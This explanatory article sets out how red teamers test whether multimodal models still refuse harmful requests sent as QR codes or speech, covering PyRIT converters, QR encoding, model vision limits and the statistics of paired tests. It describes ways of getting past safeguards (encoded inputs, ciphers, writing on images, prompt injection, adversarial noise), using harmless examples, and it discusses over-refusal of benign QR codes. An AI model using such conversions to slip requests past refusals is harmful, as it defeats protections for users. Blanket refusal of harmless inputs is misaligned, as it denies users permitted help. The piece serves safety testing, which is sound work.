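# Testing whether multimodal models refuse harmful requests sent as QR codes or speech

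## What is being tested, and the terms it needs

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images or audio as well as text. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but most public tests of that training consist of typed text. Red teamers are people who deliberately test a system for harmful or unwanted behaviour. To test refusals in other formats, they take a request that a model refuses as typed text, convert it to a QR code or speech, and check whether the model still refuses.

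Microsoft's *Converters*, a documentation page for the company's red-teaming toolkit PyRIT, uses the harmless sample request "tell me how to cut down a tree". A converter (a program that turns a text request into another form before sending it) can turn those 30 characters into a QR code, which is a grid of dark and light squares, or use text-to-speech software to produce a sound file about two seconds long. The text, QR code and sound file have almost nothing in common as data, but they carry the same request, and a model that can process all three should give the same advice each time.

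The question is whether a model that refuses a typed request also refuses a request with the same meaning when it is sent as an image, such as a QR code, or as speech. It may not, because the input form determines how the request reaches the model.

### How images and sound reach the model

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For typed text, software cuts the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table. Pixels and sound waves have no such table, so most multimodal models rely on an encoder (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). The encoder is a separate neural network, already trained on images or audio, that turns the signal into a sequence of vectors. A small connector maps these into the space that the text vectors occupy, and the language model then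 processes everything as one sequence. Images and sound make up over 80% of that sequence in most reasoning tasks, according to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

A spoken request can pass along this route without ever being transcribed. The typed sentence about the tree reaches the language model as about eight vectors that were very common in its training, while the spoken sentence arrives as a longer sequence of vectors unlike any in the model's text-only training.

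A few recent models have no encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts sound into windows of 40 milliseconds and images into patches 48 pixels square, and a single linear step turns each piece into a vector of 3,840 numbers. Two seconds of speech become 50 vectors, and an image 480 pixels on a side becomes 100. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the model mixes speech with pictures and text from the first layer. They gave it 1,000 speech recordings, changed the text and the picture that came with each one, and compared the model's internal representation of the sound at every layer. Up to layer 12 of 48, the representation barely changed, and its similarity to the original stayed well above 0.9, where 1 means no change. The early layers had learned to do what an encoder does. So removing the encoder does not make the model process a spoken request the same way as a typed one, at least not in the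 first quarter of this network.

Some voice products use a chain of programs instead. Speech recognition produces a transcript, a text model answers it, and text-to-speech software reads the answer aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes both this chain and a single model that interprets audio directly. It recommends the chain to developers who want to run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), says the chain adds delay and loses tone and pacing.

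If the chain transcribes speech accurately, the language model receives the same text a user could have typed, so a spoken request tests little beyond the transcriber. A QR test would show equally little if an app decoded every code with an ordinary barcode reader and forwarded the text. Testers therefore need to know which design a product uses before interpreting the result, and some products combine the two designs. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, as Uberti and Malkani describe it, one model listens and speaks while a separate frontier model, such as GPT-5.5, handles harder questions in the background. A spoken request may pass through both models, and either could decline it.

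### The model's own refusal, and the filters around it

A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of data. In refusal training, which comes later, developers show the model examples of good responses or reward the responses that people or other models rate more highly. Some of the requests are harmful, and the good response to those is to decline. The model learns a tendency to refuse such requests, rather than a list of forbidden words.

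OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an example in audio. It is the safety report for a model that handled text, images and audio in one network. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user played a recording and asked whose voice it was, but wanted it to keep identifying the speakers of famous quotations, such as Abraham Lincoln for "four score and seven years ago". The released model correctly refused in 98% of cases, up from 83% in an early version, and correctly answered 83% of the permitted questions, up from 70%. OpenAI warned that the model might still refuse some permitted questions. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal, and making a model stricter risks causing it.

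A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI put several around GPT-4o, including an existing text classifier that checked transcripts of users' speech and blocked the output when it found erotic or violent language. Users may not be able to tell such a block from a refusal by the model, since they don't get the answer in either case.

A filter that works on transcripts may stop a harmful spoken request even if the model's own refusals fail completely on speech, but that protection disappears when someone runs the model without the filter. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues at Monash University (2024) put harmful questions to five models that accept audio. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers to almost none of them, typed or spoken. The researchers suggested that Google might have trained the model on several kinds of input from the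 start, and they also pointed to Google's explicit safety filter, but they had too little documentation to establish how much each contributed. The near-zero figure is therefore weak evidence about refusal training, though it is good news about the product as people used it in 2024.

### Who runs these tests, and why

Developers test their own models before release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI brought in more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, and converted existing text tests to speech. Outside organizations also test models, including university groups such as the one at Monash and companies that sell testing and data services.

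*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Microsoft's AI red team of a model that took an image and a text prompt. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they laid the instructions over an image as ordinary writing. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training. It is a clear instance of the pattern testers look for, in which a model refuses a request in one form but complies with it in another. The account is anecdotal because it omits the model's name and refusal rates, and it covers visible writing, not QR codes.

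Researchers run these tests because refusals that work on typed text are no longer enough. People now routinely upload photographs and documents, and they talk to models. In July 2026 OpenAI announced new default voice models for free and paying ChatGPT users, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). A refusal that holds only for typed text protects little in such a product, because someone who wants harmful help needs only one form of input that works.

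Typed text may not always be the best-defended form, however. At Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that got harmful help, was 35% for the text-only prompts and 31% for those with an image. GPT-4o did worse on text alone (30% against 8%), while Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus did worse when an image was involved (45% against 32%). These figures do not isolate the effect of a plain conversion, because the red teamers used various attack strategies in both halves and some of the prompts with images kept the harmful words in typed text. They are still a good reason to measure the difference for each model rather than assume which form is better defended.

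### Four neighbouring tests

Researchers study several other ways of getting past a model's safeguards with images, sound or odd-looking text, and discussions of one kind of test often include results from another.

A **prompt injection** test checks whose instructions the model follows. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the sender has added a line telling the assistant to reply with a pancake recipe. If the user gets a recipe, the injection has worked. The recipe is harmless, but the assistant has still failed because it obeyed a third party whose words it should have treated as material to summarise. A QR code can also carry an injection, for instance on a poster that a user photographs. In the refusal test, the user makes the request and wants the answer, so only the content of the request is in question. The literature uses the term "prompt injection" loosely,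 so it is safer to look at who planted the instruction than at the label. In the classic case in *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, the user types the hijacking instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues also classify their writing-on-an-image case as prompt injection, even though the user supplied the image.

**Optimised noise.** An attacker can make a model go wrong by adding changes to an image or recording that are too slight for a person to notice. A harmless example is a photograph of an oak that still looks like an oak to a person but that an image classifier labels as a bus. Finding the right changes usually means computing gradients, which involves using the model's internal numbers to work out how each small change to the input would shift the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and typically requires full access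 to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. They also found that basic techniques often worked just as well. Converting a request to a QR code or to speech is one of these basic techniques. It requires no access to the model's internals, and a person can still recover the request by scanning the code with a phone or listening to the recording.

**Jointly harmful pairs.** A photograph of a birch and the typed question "how do I cut this down?" together amount to the sentence from Microsoft's sample, though neither contains the whole request. Some researchers build harmful requests in this way, from parts that are each innocent. A model can fail on them because it judges each part separately and misses what they mean together. A QR code or a recording, by contrast, contains the whole request. The distinction blurs slightly in practice, since an image or a sound often needs a typed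 instruction saying what the model should do with it. Yang and colleagues sent such an instruction with each recorded question. To deal with this, they also ran a typed version of the question with nearly the same instruction around it.

**Text ciphers.** Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data in letters, digits and a few symbols, and it turns the tree request into dGVsbCBtZSBob3cgdG8gY3V0IGRvd24gYSB0cmVl. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, gives "gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr". Both are still typed text that reaches the model through the ordinary lookup of tokens, so they test whether the model still refuses a request when it is spelled strangely. Red-teaming tools have far more text-to-text converters than any other kind. Of the 82 converters that Microsoft lists for PyRIT, 63 turn text into other text, one makes QR codes and one makes speech.

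Of the four, ciphers are the most similar to QR codes, since both are encodings that people cannot read by eye. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often understand Base64 but smaller ones may not, so attacking a small model with encoded requests is probably a waste of effort. This applies to both ciphers and QR codes. If a model cannot read a QR code, its failure to help is not a refusal.

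## How a request becomes a QR code, and whether a model can read it

A QR code stores text in a form meant for scanners. The Japanese company Denso Wave introduced the format in 1994 to label car parts, and phones now have built-in software that reads it by reversing each step of the encoding. A model that looks at the image without such software has to do the same work itself, so knowing the steps helps in judging whether it can.

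### From a sentence to a grid

The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *QR code bar code symbology specification* (2024), divides encoding into seven steps: data analysis, data encoding, error correction, structuring the final message, placement in the grid, masking, and adding format information. The sample request "tell me how to cut down a tree" can illustrate these steps.

The encoder first checks which characters the text contains. QR codes have compact modes for digits and for capital letters, but this request is in lowercase. The encoder therefore uses byte mode, which stores each character as eight bits. The letter "t" becomes 01110100 and "e" becomes 01100101. The 30 characters, spaces included, take 240 bits.

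The encoder puts a short header in front of the text. According to Thonky's tutorial *Data Encoding*, the header consists of four bits for the mode (0100 for bytes) and, in smaller codes, eight bits for the number of characters (here 00011110, 30 in binary). Four zeros mark the end of the text. The encoder splits the resulting 256 bits into 32 groups of eight, called codewords. The smallest grid that can hold this request has room for 34 data codewords, so the encoder fills the last two with fixed padding.

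The header is 12 bits long, so the codewords don't line up with the letters. The first codeword, 01000001, contains the mode and half of the character count. The second, 11100111, contains the other half of the count and the first half of the "t". Every later letter is also split across two codewords, so one misread codeword can damage two letters.

Next the encoder adds codewords for error correction, which let a scanner recover the message from a scratched or dirty label. It uses Reed–Solomon coding, which treats the data codewords as the coefficients of a polynomial and divides it by a fixed polynomial, in an arithmetic with only 256 numbers. The coefficients of the remainder become the correction codewords. The tree request gets ten, for a total of 44. A scanner checks whether the data and correction codewords are still consistent and, if they aren't, solves for the errors. Each wrong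 codeword has two unknowns (where it is and what it should have been), so repairing it takes two correction codewords, and ten can repair at most five errors.

The standard has four levels of correction, and Thonky gives their approximate strength:

| Level | Share of codewords a scanner can repair |
|---|---|
| L | 7% |
| M | 15% |
| Q | 25% |
| H | 30% |

The percentages apply to whole codewords. One misread square spoils its codeword just as thoroughly as eight do.

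The encoder then draws a grid of dark and light squares, called modules. A scanner uses large square patterns in three of the corners to find the code and tell which way up it is, and other fixed patterns to help work out the position of each module. The data fill most of the remaining space. According to the documentation of php-qrcode, a software library, the bits start at the bottom right and run upwards in a column two modules wide, then continue in the next column. A codeword usually forms a block two modules wide and four high.

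In the masking step, the encoder swaps dark and light in some modules according to a rule. Thonky's *Data Masking* explains that the standard defines eight such rules, one of which swaps the colours in every even-numbered row, and that masking makes the code easier to scan. Without it, a code could contain large blank areas or shapes that a scanner might mistake for the corner patterns. The encoder records which mask it used, together with the correction level, in a few modules near the corners. Even a reader that sees every module correctly will get gibberish unless it undoes the mask.

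Finally, a light border four modules wide separates the code from whatever surrounds it.

### How big the code gets

QR codes come in 40 sizes, called versions. Version *n* has 17 + 4*n* modules on each side, so the smallest code is 21 modules square and the largest is 177. At the lowest error-correction level, the largest code holds 7,089 digits, 4,296 characters from the capital-letter set, or 2,953 bytes.

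Microsoft's *Image Converters*, another page of the PyRIT documentation, shows an example in which the toolkit's QR converter turns the address of PyRIT's repository, https://github.com/microsoft/PyRIT, into an image 111 pixels square. The converter draws each module 3 pixels wide by default, so the image is 37 modules across. Subtracting the 4-module border on each side leaves 29 modules, the width of a version 3 code (17 + 4 × 3).

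The capacity table of LEADTOOLS, a barcode software company, confirms that the address needs this size. The address has 34 characters, some of them lowercase, and a version 2 code holds at most 32 bytes. Version 3 holds 53 bytes at level L, 42 at level M and 32 at level Q.

The correction level in the example has to be inferred. In Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_converter.qr_code_converter*, the converter passes the text to a library called Segno without setting a level. Segno's *Boost error correction level* explains that the library raises the level whenever it can do so without making the code bigger. The repository address should therefore get level M. The tree request, at 30 characters, fits into version 2 only at level L, because level M has room for just 26. Its code is 25 modules a side, or 99 pixels with the border, and has weaker error correction than the code for the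 longer address. A tester who converts a list of requests with the default settings will get codes that differ in correction level as well as size.

Longer requests make denser grids:

| Version | Modules per side | Modules in total | Longest text in bytes (level L) | Side of PyRIT's default image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 441 | 17 | 87 pixels |
| 2 | 25 | 625 | 32 | 99 pixels |
| 3 | 29 | 841 | 53 | 111 pixels |
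| 10 | 57 | 3,249 | 271 | 195 pixels |
| 40 | 177 | 31,329 | 2,953 | 555 pixels |

PyRIT draws each module (one square of the QR code) 3 pixels wide by default, so longer requests produce larger images. A scanning program can easily read modules of that size in a clean digital image, but a model may struggle to. One of Gemma-4 12B's 48-pixel patches would cover 16 by 16 modules, so a single vector would have to preserve the colours of 256 modules, or up to 32 codewords of 8 modules each. Testers can enlarge the modules by changing one setting, which should make them easier to tell apart unless the product shrinks large images before the model receives them.

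### Three ways a system may read the code

The model may decode the QR code directly from the image, without help from other software. Sending a harmful request this way tests both whether the model can read the code and whether its refusal training covers a request that arrives as a QR code. A model that reasons at length may write out the decoded sentence before it answers. The request is then also present as ordinary text, which gives the model another chance to recognise it as harmful.

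A model that can run programs can decode a QR code more easily, using a few lines of Python and a free library such as ZXing, ZBar or OpenCV. The model then receives the exact sentence as tokens, much as if the user had typed it, except that the words come from a tool's output instead of the user's message. Decoding the image this way tests whether the model still refuses a harmful request that it finds in tool output, and has little to do with vision.

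As a defence against prompt injection, a model may treat text in tool output as third-party material and decline to act on any request in it. Such a model would refuse a harmful request in a QR code, but the result would be misleading because the model would also refuse the harmless request about the tree. Sending both requests shows whether the model refuses because the request is harmful or because it came from tool output.

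A product may also decode the image before the model is involved. *EgoQR* (Moslehpour, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Meta built for wearable devices such as camera glasses. A small neural network finds the codes in a photograph, and an enhanced version of ZXing decodes them. If decoding fails, the system tries again with inverted colours, other sizes, stronger contrast and finally an artificially sharpened image. The decoded text then goes to an application, which shows it to the user. If an application instead passed the text to a language model, testing whether the model refuses would be little different from testing it with a typed request.

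Decoding software also fails to read some codes. In 528 everyday photographs containing 697 codes, Meta's system found 94% of the codes and decoded 71% of those, for an overall success rate of 67%. Most of the decoding failures involved small, dense codes. But the codes in these photographs were blurred, tilted and badly lit, and a file straight from PyRIT has none of those problems, so a conventional decoder should read it almost every time.

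The same model can give opposite results across the three routes. It may be unable to read a harmful request without tools but read it perfectly with them, and then either refuse or comply. A tester using the developer's API can usually control which tools the model has, but someone testing a consumer app may not know whether it ran a decoder in the background. A report that a model "refused a QR code" means little without that information.

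### How well models see squares

To decode a QR code by sight, a model must first tell dark modules from light ones and track each one's position. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested a simpler version of this task on Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking, three leading models of early 2026.

He made 15 grids of 15 by 15 cells, with between 24 and 94 of the 225 cells filled, and produced two images of each. One image showed empty cells as full stops and filled cells as hash signs. The other showed filled cells as black squares on white, without gridlines. He told the models to copy out each grid as text from the image, without using code or image-processing tools.

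| Model | Cells correct, text symbols | Cells correct, squares | F1, text symbols | F1, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 66.9% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3% | 65.9% | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% | 28.7% |

F1 combines two proportions: how many of the filled cells the model found, and how many of the cells it marked as filled really were. (The paper's abstract gives the accuracy for squares as 60–73%, a wider range than these detailed results.)

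Accuracy overstates how well the models read squares. About 27% of the cells were filled, so an answer that left every cell blank would have scored about 73%. Gemini did no better than that, and the other two models did worse. Levental points out that F1 is a more informative measure here, and it fell by 34 to 54 percentage points when squares replaced symbols.

The models also failed in different ways. Claude reported too few filled cells (45 on average, when there were 60) and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT reported far too many on the fuller grids and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 cells instead of 15. Gemini was the best of the three on sparse grids, but once more than a fifth of the cells were filled, it produced repeated L-shapes unrelated to the image. Adding gridlines, which Levental tried only with Claude, made almost no difference.

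Levental suggests that the models behave as if they had one good way of recognising characters and a much cruder way of handling everything else. He infers this from the answers alone and calls it a description of behaviour. He also considers whether the models might have shrunk the images until the details disappeared, but argues that this would have affected symbols and squares alike. A QR code has no characters to recognise and consists entirely of the kind of pattern that the models copied badly.

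### What those error rates would do to a QR code

The following estimate is an inference from Levental's results, since his grids were not QR codes. Suppose a model identifies each module correctly 73% of the time, the best result for squares, and that its errors are independent. A codeword is read correctly only if all eight of its modules are right, which has a probability of 0.73 to the power of 8, or about 8%. About 92% of the codewords would therefore be wrong, far more than the roughly 30% that the strongest correction level can repair.

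The models' 91% accuracy on text symbols would not be enough either, because they would read a little under half of the codewords correctly. Level H requires roughly 70% of codewords to be correct, so a model would have to identify about 95.6% of the modules correctly. For level L, which the tree request gets under PyRIT's default settings, it would have to identify about 99%.

The errors are probably not independent, because a model that loses its place in a row gets a whole run of modules wrong while others stay intact. Errors that cluster damage fewer codewords, but if 27% of the modules are wrong, at least about 27% of the codewords still contain an error. Level H could only just correct that minimum, and it is well beyond what levels L and M can correct, which are the levels PyRIT's defaults give the two examples above.

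The 73% is probably too high for QR codes as well, since Gemini reached it largely by leaving cells blank. About half of the modules in a QR code are dark, so leaving everything blank would score only about 50%. If the three models identified dark and light modules as reliably as they identified filled and empty cells on Levental's grids, they would get between 54% and 58% of the modules right. At 58%, a model would read about one codeword in 80 correctly.

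Unlike a scanner, a language model can guess the intended text when a few letters are wrong. For example, it could recover "tell me how to cut down a tree" from "tell me hov to cut dowm a tree" without Reed–Solomon error correction. At 73% accuracy, however, only two or three of the 30 characters would be right, too few for anyone to guess the sentence.

This reasoning assumes that a model reads a QR code one module at a time. A model trained on many codes might instead recognise familiar pieces. Text sits in fixed positions in a small code, so addresses beginning with "https://" share part of their pattern if they share a version and a mask. An unfamiliar sentence offers much less to recognise, and changing even one letter alters the correction codewords and possibly the mask. A model might also recognise that an image looks like a QR code and make up a plausible address. Gemini's invented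 L-shapes show that a model can give a confident answer unrelated to the image.

Levental's study is small. He ran each condition once per model, except for a second Gemini run that gave worse results and that he left out of the main results. He used the companies' websites, which may compress or resize uploaded images, and he tried only one set of instructions. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between symbols and squares, because it is so large and so consistent across three companies' models. Models released since February 2026 may read squares better.

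### Direct tests of QR codes

A brief search of research preprints found no measurement of how often models from 2025 or 2026 decode QR codes correctly, by sight or with tools, and no refusal rate for harmful requests sent as QR codes. The search did not cover news reports or company publications, so such figures may well exist. Microsoft's documentation gives neither figure, because its QR example ends when the converter has produced the image, before any model receives it.

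For now, a model that has to read QR codes by sight will probably fail to help usually because it cannot read the request, not because it refuses. A good score on this kind of test may therefore not last. If the developer later gives the model a tool that decodes images, or a new version sees better, the model will start to read harmful requests in QR codes, and the test will measure for the first time whether it refuses them.

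## How to measure the difference in refusals between forms of input

Testers can separate refusals from failures to read the input by sending the same requests in every form and checking whether the model understood each one.

### The same requests in every form

In a paired design, the tester sends each request to the model as typed text and again in each other form, then compares the answers request by request. Models refuse some requests far more readily than others, so if the tester used different requests for text and speech, any difference in refusals might come from the requests rather than the form.

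The tester also keeps everything else constant, including the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer gives harmful help).

If a QR code comes with the typed sentence "Answer the request in this code", the typed version should have a matching sentence, such as "Answer the request below". If the sentence and the input form both change, a tester cannot tell which one affected the refusal rate. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a test of wording on HADES, a collection of harmful prompts that combine images with text. Every model in the test refused less often when neutral wording replaced the original unsafe wording.

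An image can affect refusals even when it has nothing to do with the request. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested the same typed requests with a harmful image, a blank image and no image. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of harmful requests in every condition. But Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% with no image and between 88% and 99% with any image, even a blank one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often with a harmful image (76.9%) than with no image (90.7%). A useful extra control for a QR test is to send the typed request with a QR code that holds one harmless word. This separates the effect of having a code in the conversation from the effect of putting the request inside it.

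Testers should also send harmless requests, such as the one about the tree, in every form to check whether the model refuses all QR codes, whatever they contain.

The requests also need checking to confirm that they are harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked again at ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as prohibited political activity. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model is right to answer an allowed question, so counting the answer as a failure inflates the attack success rate. It can also distort the comparison between forms of input, because if the model answers the typed question but can't read the QR code, the code appears to have made it safer.

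Converting only the requests that the model refused as text can show an effect where none exists, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of helping with each of 200 harmful requests, whatever the form. In one round of typed text, it refuses about 192 of them. If the tester then sends those 192 as speech, the model will help with about eight, and speech will seem to have caused the model to help with them when it had no effect. Comparing the two forms on all 200 requests avoids this error.

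### The test as a PyRIT pipeline

In PyRIT, the test is a pipeline with five parts: a request set, a converter, a target, a scorer and a stored record.

The request set is a list of texts, called objectives in PyRIT. The tester sends each objective unchanged in the typed condition and uses a converter to turn it into a QR code or a recording for the other conditions. The target is whatever receives the prompt, usually a model behind a developer's API. PyRIT also has a target that only prints the converted prompt, for testers who have to enter prompts into a product by hand. PyRIT's term for the judge is "scorer".

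The stored record Microsoft shows for the tree request contains the original and converted text, a conversation number, the number of turns and the time taken. Its outcome is "undetermined" because the example has no scorer. PyRIT can convert and send a request without measuring the response.

The same example runs two converters in a row. One asks a language model to reword the request, which turns "cut down a tree" into "fell a tree". Rewording may help someone looking for any weakness, but in a paired test the two versions would then differ in wording as well as form. Testers who want to measure the effect of a QR code should use the QR converter alone.

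PyRIT can also transcribe a model's spoken replies so that the same judge can score spoken and typed answers.

The judge should see the original request as text, since it may be no better at reading QR codes than the model under test. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar precaution in a draft benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes tests of AI systems. For prompts with images, the benchmark's judge receives a description of the image written by a person, because earlier work had found that many models did not understand the images.

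### Four measures, and what a single score merges

The refusal gap, *G*, is the difference between the attack success rates, *A*, in two input forms:

*G* = *A*(new form) − *A*(text)

If a model helps with 4% of harmful requests as text and 9% as speech, the gap is +5 percentage points. A positive gap means the model helps with harmful requests more often when they are sent in the new form.

The read rate, *R*, is the share of converted requests whose content the model recovers correctly. Testers also need a separate over-refusal rate for each form.

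The refusal gap depends on how often a model gives harmful help, not how often it refuses. The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because a model can respond without refusing or giving harmful help. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models that accept text, images and sound. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received harmful requests that combined all three, it gave harmful answers to 11% of those it understood and refused 67%, leaving about a fifth where it did neither. In one of the paper's examples, another model began listing steps but avoided explicit harmful content and moved on to warnings.

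A low attack success rate can therefore come from several kinds of behaviour:

| What happened | Harmful help? | What it says about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the request and refused it | No | The refusal carried over to the new form |
| The model read the request and helped | Yes | The refusal did not carry over |
| The model could not read the request and guessed | Almost never | Nothing |
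| The model refused because a QR code looked suspicious | No | The model is wary of the form, whatever it contains |

Testers can detect the suspicion in the last row by sending harmless requests. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests sent as text but 30% of those sent as QR codes, it probably refuses many harmful codes for reasons that have little to do with their content. Those refusals may still protect people, but the model also fails users who scan a menu or a train ticket.

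### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester sends 200 harmful requests as text and the same 200 as QR codes. The model gives harmful help with 8 of the typed requests (4%) and 6 of the QR codes (3%). The refusal gap is −1 point, so QR codes look slightly safer than text.

But the model could read only 40 of the codes, and all six failures are among them. Splitting the requests by whether the model read the code changes the result:

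| Requests | Number | Harmful help as text | Harmful help as QR code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code read | 40 | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) | +10 points |
| Code not read | 160 | 6 (3.75%) | 0 (0%) | −3.75 points |
| All | 200 | 8 (4%) | 6 (3%) | −1 point |

The overall gap is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by their share of the requests: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3.75 = −1. QR codes appear safer only because the model could not read 160 of them. If a new version of the model read every code and failed to refuse as often as it does now on the codes it can read, the attack success rate would rise from 3% to 15%.

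The text figure for the 40 readable requests has to be calculated from those same 40 requests. Comparing 15% with the overall 4% would give a difference of +11 points and mix requests the model read with requests it didn't.

With only forty requests, the +10 points might be due to chance. The exact McNemar test checks this using only the discordant requests, those with a different outcome in the two forms. If both requests that failed as text also failed as QR codes, the discordant requests are the four that failed only as QR codes. If the form made no difference, each of these four would be equally likely to fail in either form, and the chance of all four failing in the same form, whether text or QR code, would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is suggestive but not established.

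Testers need to keep the result for every request because the totals alone are not enough for this test. If the two requests that failed as text had been refused as QR codes, eight requests would be discordant, six in one direction and two in the other, and the probability would be about 0.29. With Goel and colleagues' benchmark, testers can count both the switches from acceptable to harmful answers and the switches back, which the test requires.

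Getting a p-value below 0.05 would take at least six discordant requests, all in the same direction. At the rate in the example, that would require about 60 readable codes, or 300 requests in total. The low read rate means the test needs more requests and is also hard to interpret.

### Finding out what the model read

The worked example assumed that the tester knew which 40 codes the model had read. If the model used a program to decode the images and the tester can see the program's output, that output shows which codes the model read. Otherwise the tester needs another way to find out.

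A tester can check whether the model is able to read each QR code by asking it to transcribe the code. This has to happen in a separate conversation, because a transcript would add the harmful request to the refusal test as ordinary text. The model may also refuse to transcribe a request because it has read it and recognised it as harmful, and the tester might then wrongly count that request as unread.

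Pan and colleagues used a less strict check of whether the model understood each item. They had the model describe what it perceived in the input, and five language models compared the description with the original text. They then calculated the rates of harmful answers and refusals using only the items that passed this check. Describing and answering happen in separate runs, so the model might understand an item in one and misread it in the other.

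*MMAligner* (2026) found that refusal rates fell by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Gemini 3 Flash when harmful requests came with images instead of as text alone. The versions with images might have conveyed the harmful intent less clearly, so the researchers had both models judge whether the two versions of each prompt had the same intent. The models judged that they did for 97% and 98% of the harmful prompts. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, but this check doesn't completely rule it out, because seeing the typed version gives a model a strong hint about what the image means.

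A tester can also estimate the read rate with harmless stand-ins. For each harmful request, the tester writes a harmless one of the same length, converts it to a QR code with the same version and correction level, and asks the model for a transcript, which it has no reason to refuse. If the model reads 40 of 200 stand-ins, the read rate is about 20%. A model that gives harmful help with a specific request has almost always read it, so dividing the attack success rate by the read rate estimates how often the model helps with harmful requests it can read. In the example, that gives 3% ÷ 20% = 15%, as before.

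The estimate is rough, however. With 40 successes in 200, the true read rate could plausibly be from 15% to 26%, which puts the failure rate between about 12% and 20%, even before allowing for chance variation in the six failures. Stand-ins also give only a group average. They don't show which harmful codes the model read, so the tester can't match those codes to their typed results and run the paired test.

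A refusal that mentions the subject of the request shows that the model read it, but a stock refusal doesn't show whether it did. Counting only the answers that show the model read the request biases the result. Suppose the model read 40 QR codes, helped with 6, refused 14 while naming the subject, and gave stock refusals to the other 20. Leaving out the stock refusals would raise the measured failure rate from 15% (6 of 40) to 30% (6 of 20).

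### Why readable requests tend to be short

Even if we know exactly what the model read, the requests it can read are not a random sample. Longer requests need QR codes with more modules, so the ones it can read will probably be mostly short.

Length matters because a request of 30 characters has to be blunt, while one of 250 has room for background, reasons and details, which may make a model more or less likely to refuse it. Using text results for the same requests, as in the worked example, keeps the comparison fair. But the +10 points would then apply mainly to short, blunt requests, and might not hold for the 160 requests the model could not read.

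One remedy is to report results separately for each QR version. Another is to write every request to fit the same version, for example within the 32 bytes of version 2 at level L, and state that the conclusion covers only requests of that length. Larger modules would also help if they raised the read rate, because fewer requests would drop out.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. If one model reads only the 40 easiest codes and another reads all 200, their failure rates on the codes they can read come from different sets of requests. A fair comparison would use only the requests that both models read.

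### Errors by the judge

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. It makes mistakes in both directions. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If the judge catches a share *t* of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the acceptable ones, the measured attack success rate will on average be

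*A*(measured) = *t* × *A* + *f* × (1 − *A*)

Because most answers in a refusal test are acceptable, even a small *f* matters. For example, a model might truly give harmful help 4% of the time in both text and speech. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in both forms but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers to text and 5% of acceptable answers to speech, the measured rates will be 5.5% and 8.4%, a gap of almost 3 points caused entirely by the judge's errors.

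A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still measure different rates of harmful help when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful help exactly half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each model.

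When the judge's error rates are the same for both forms of input, they don't create a gap, but they multiply a real one by *t* − *f*, the share of harmful answers the judge catches minus the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. On 921 test items, Goel and colleagues' text judge for the MLCommons benchmark missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. With those error rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5, and a true attack success rate of 4% as roughly 32%. The team chose this judge over four alternatives because they considered missed harm worse than false alarms. They said its accuracy was too low for a full release, but its results were stable enough to sort systems into broad grades.

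The judge may well make different errors on answers to QR codes than on answers to text. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges tend to wrongly flag answers containing invented content, which a model will produce if it can't read a QR code and guesses. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method. It should also be reported separately for each form of input.

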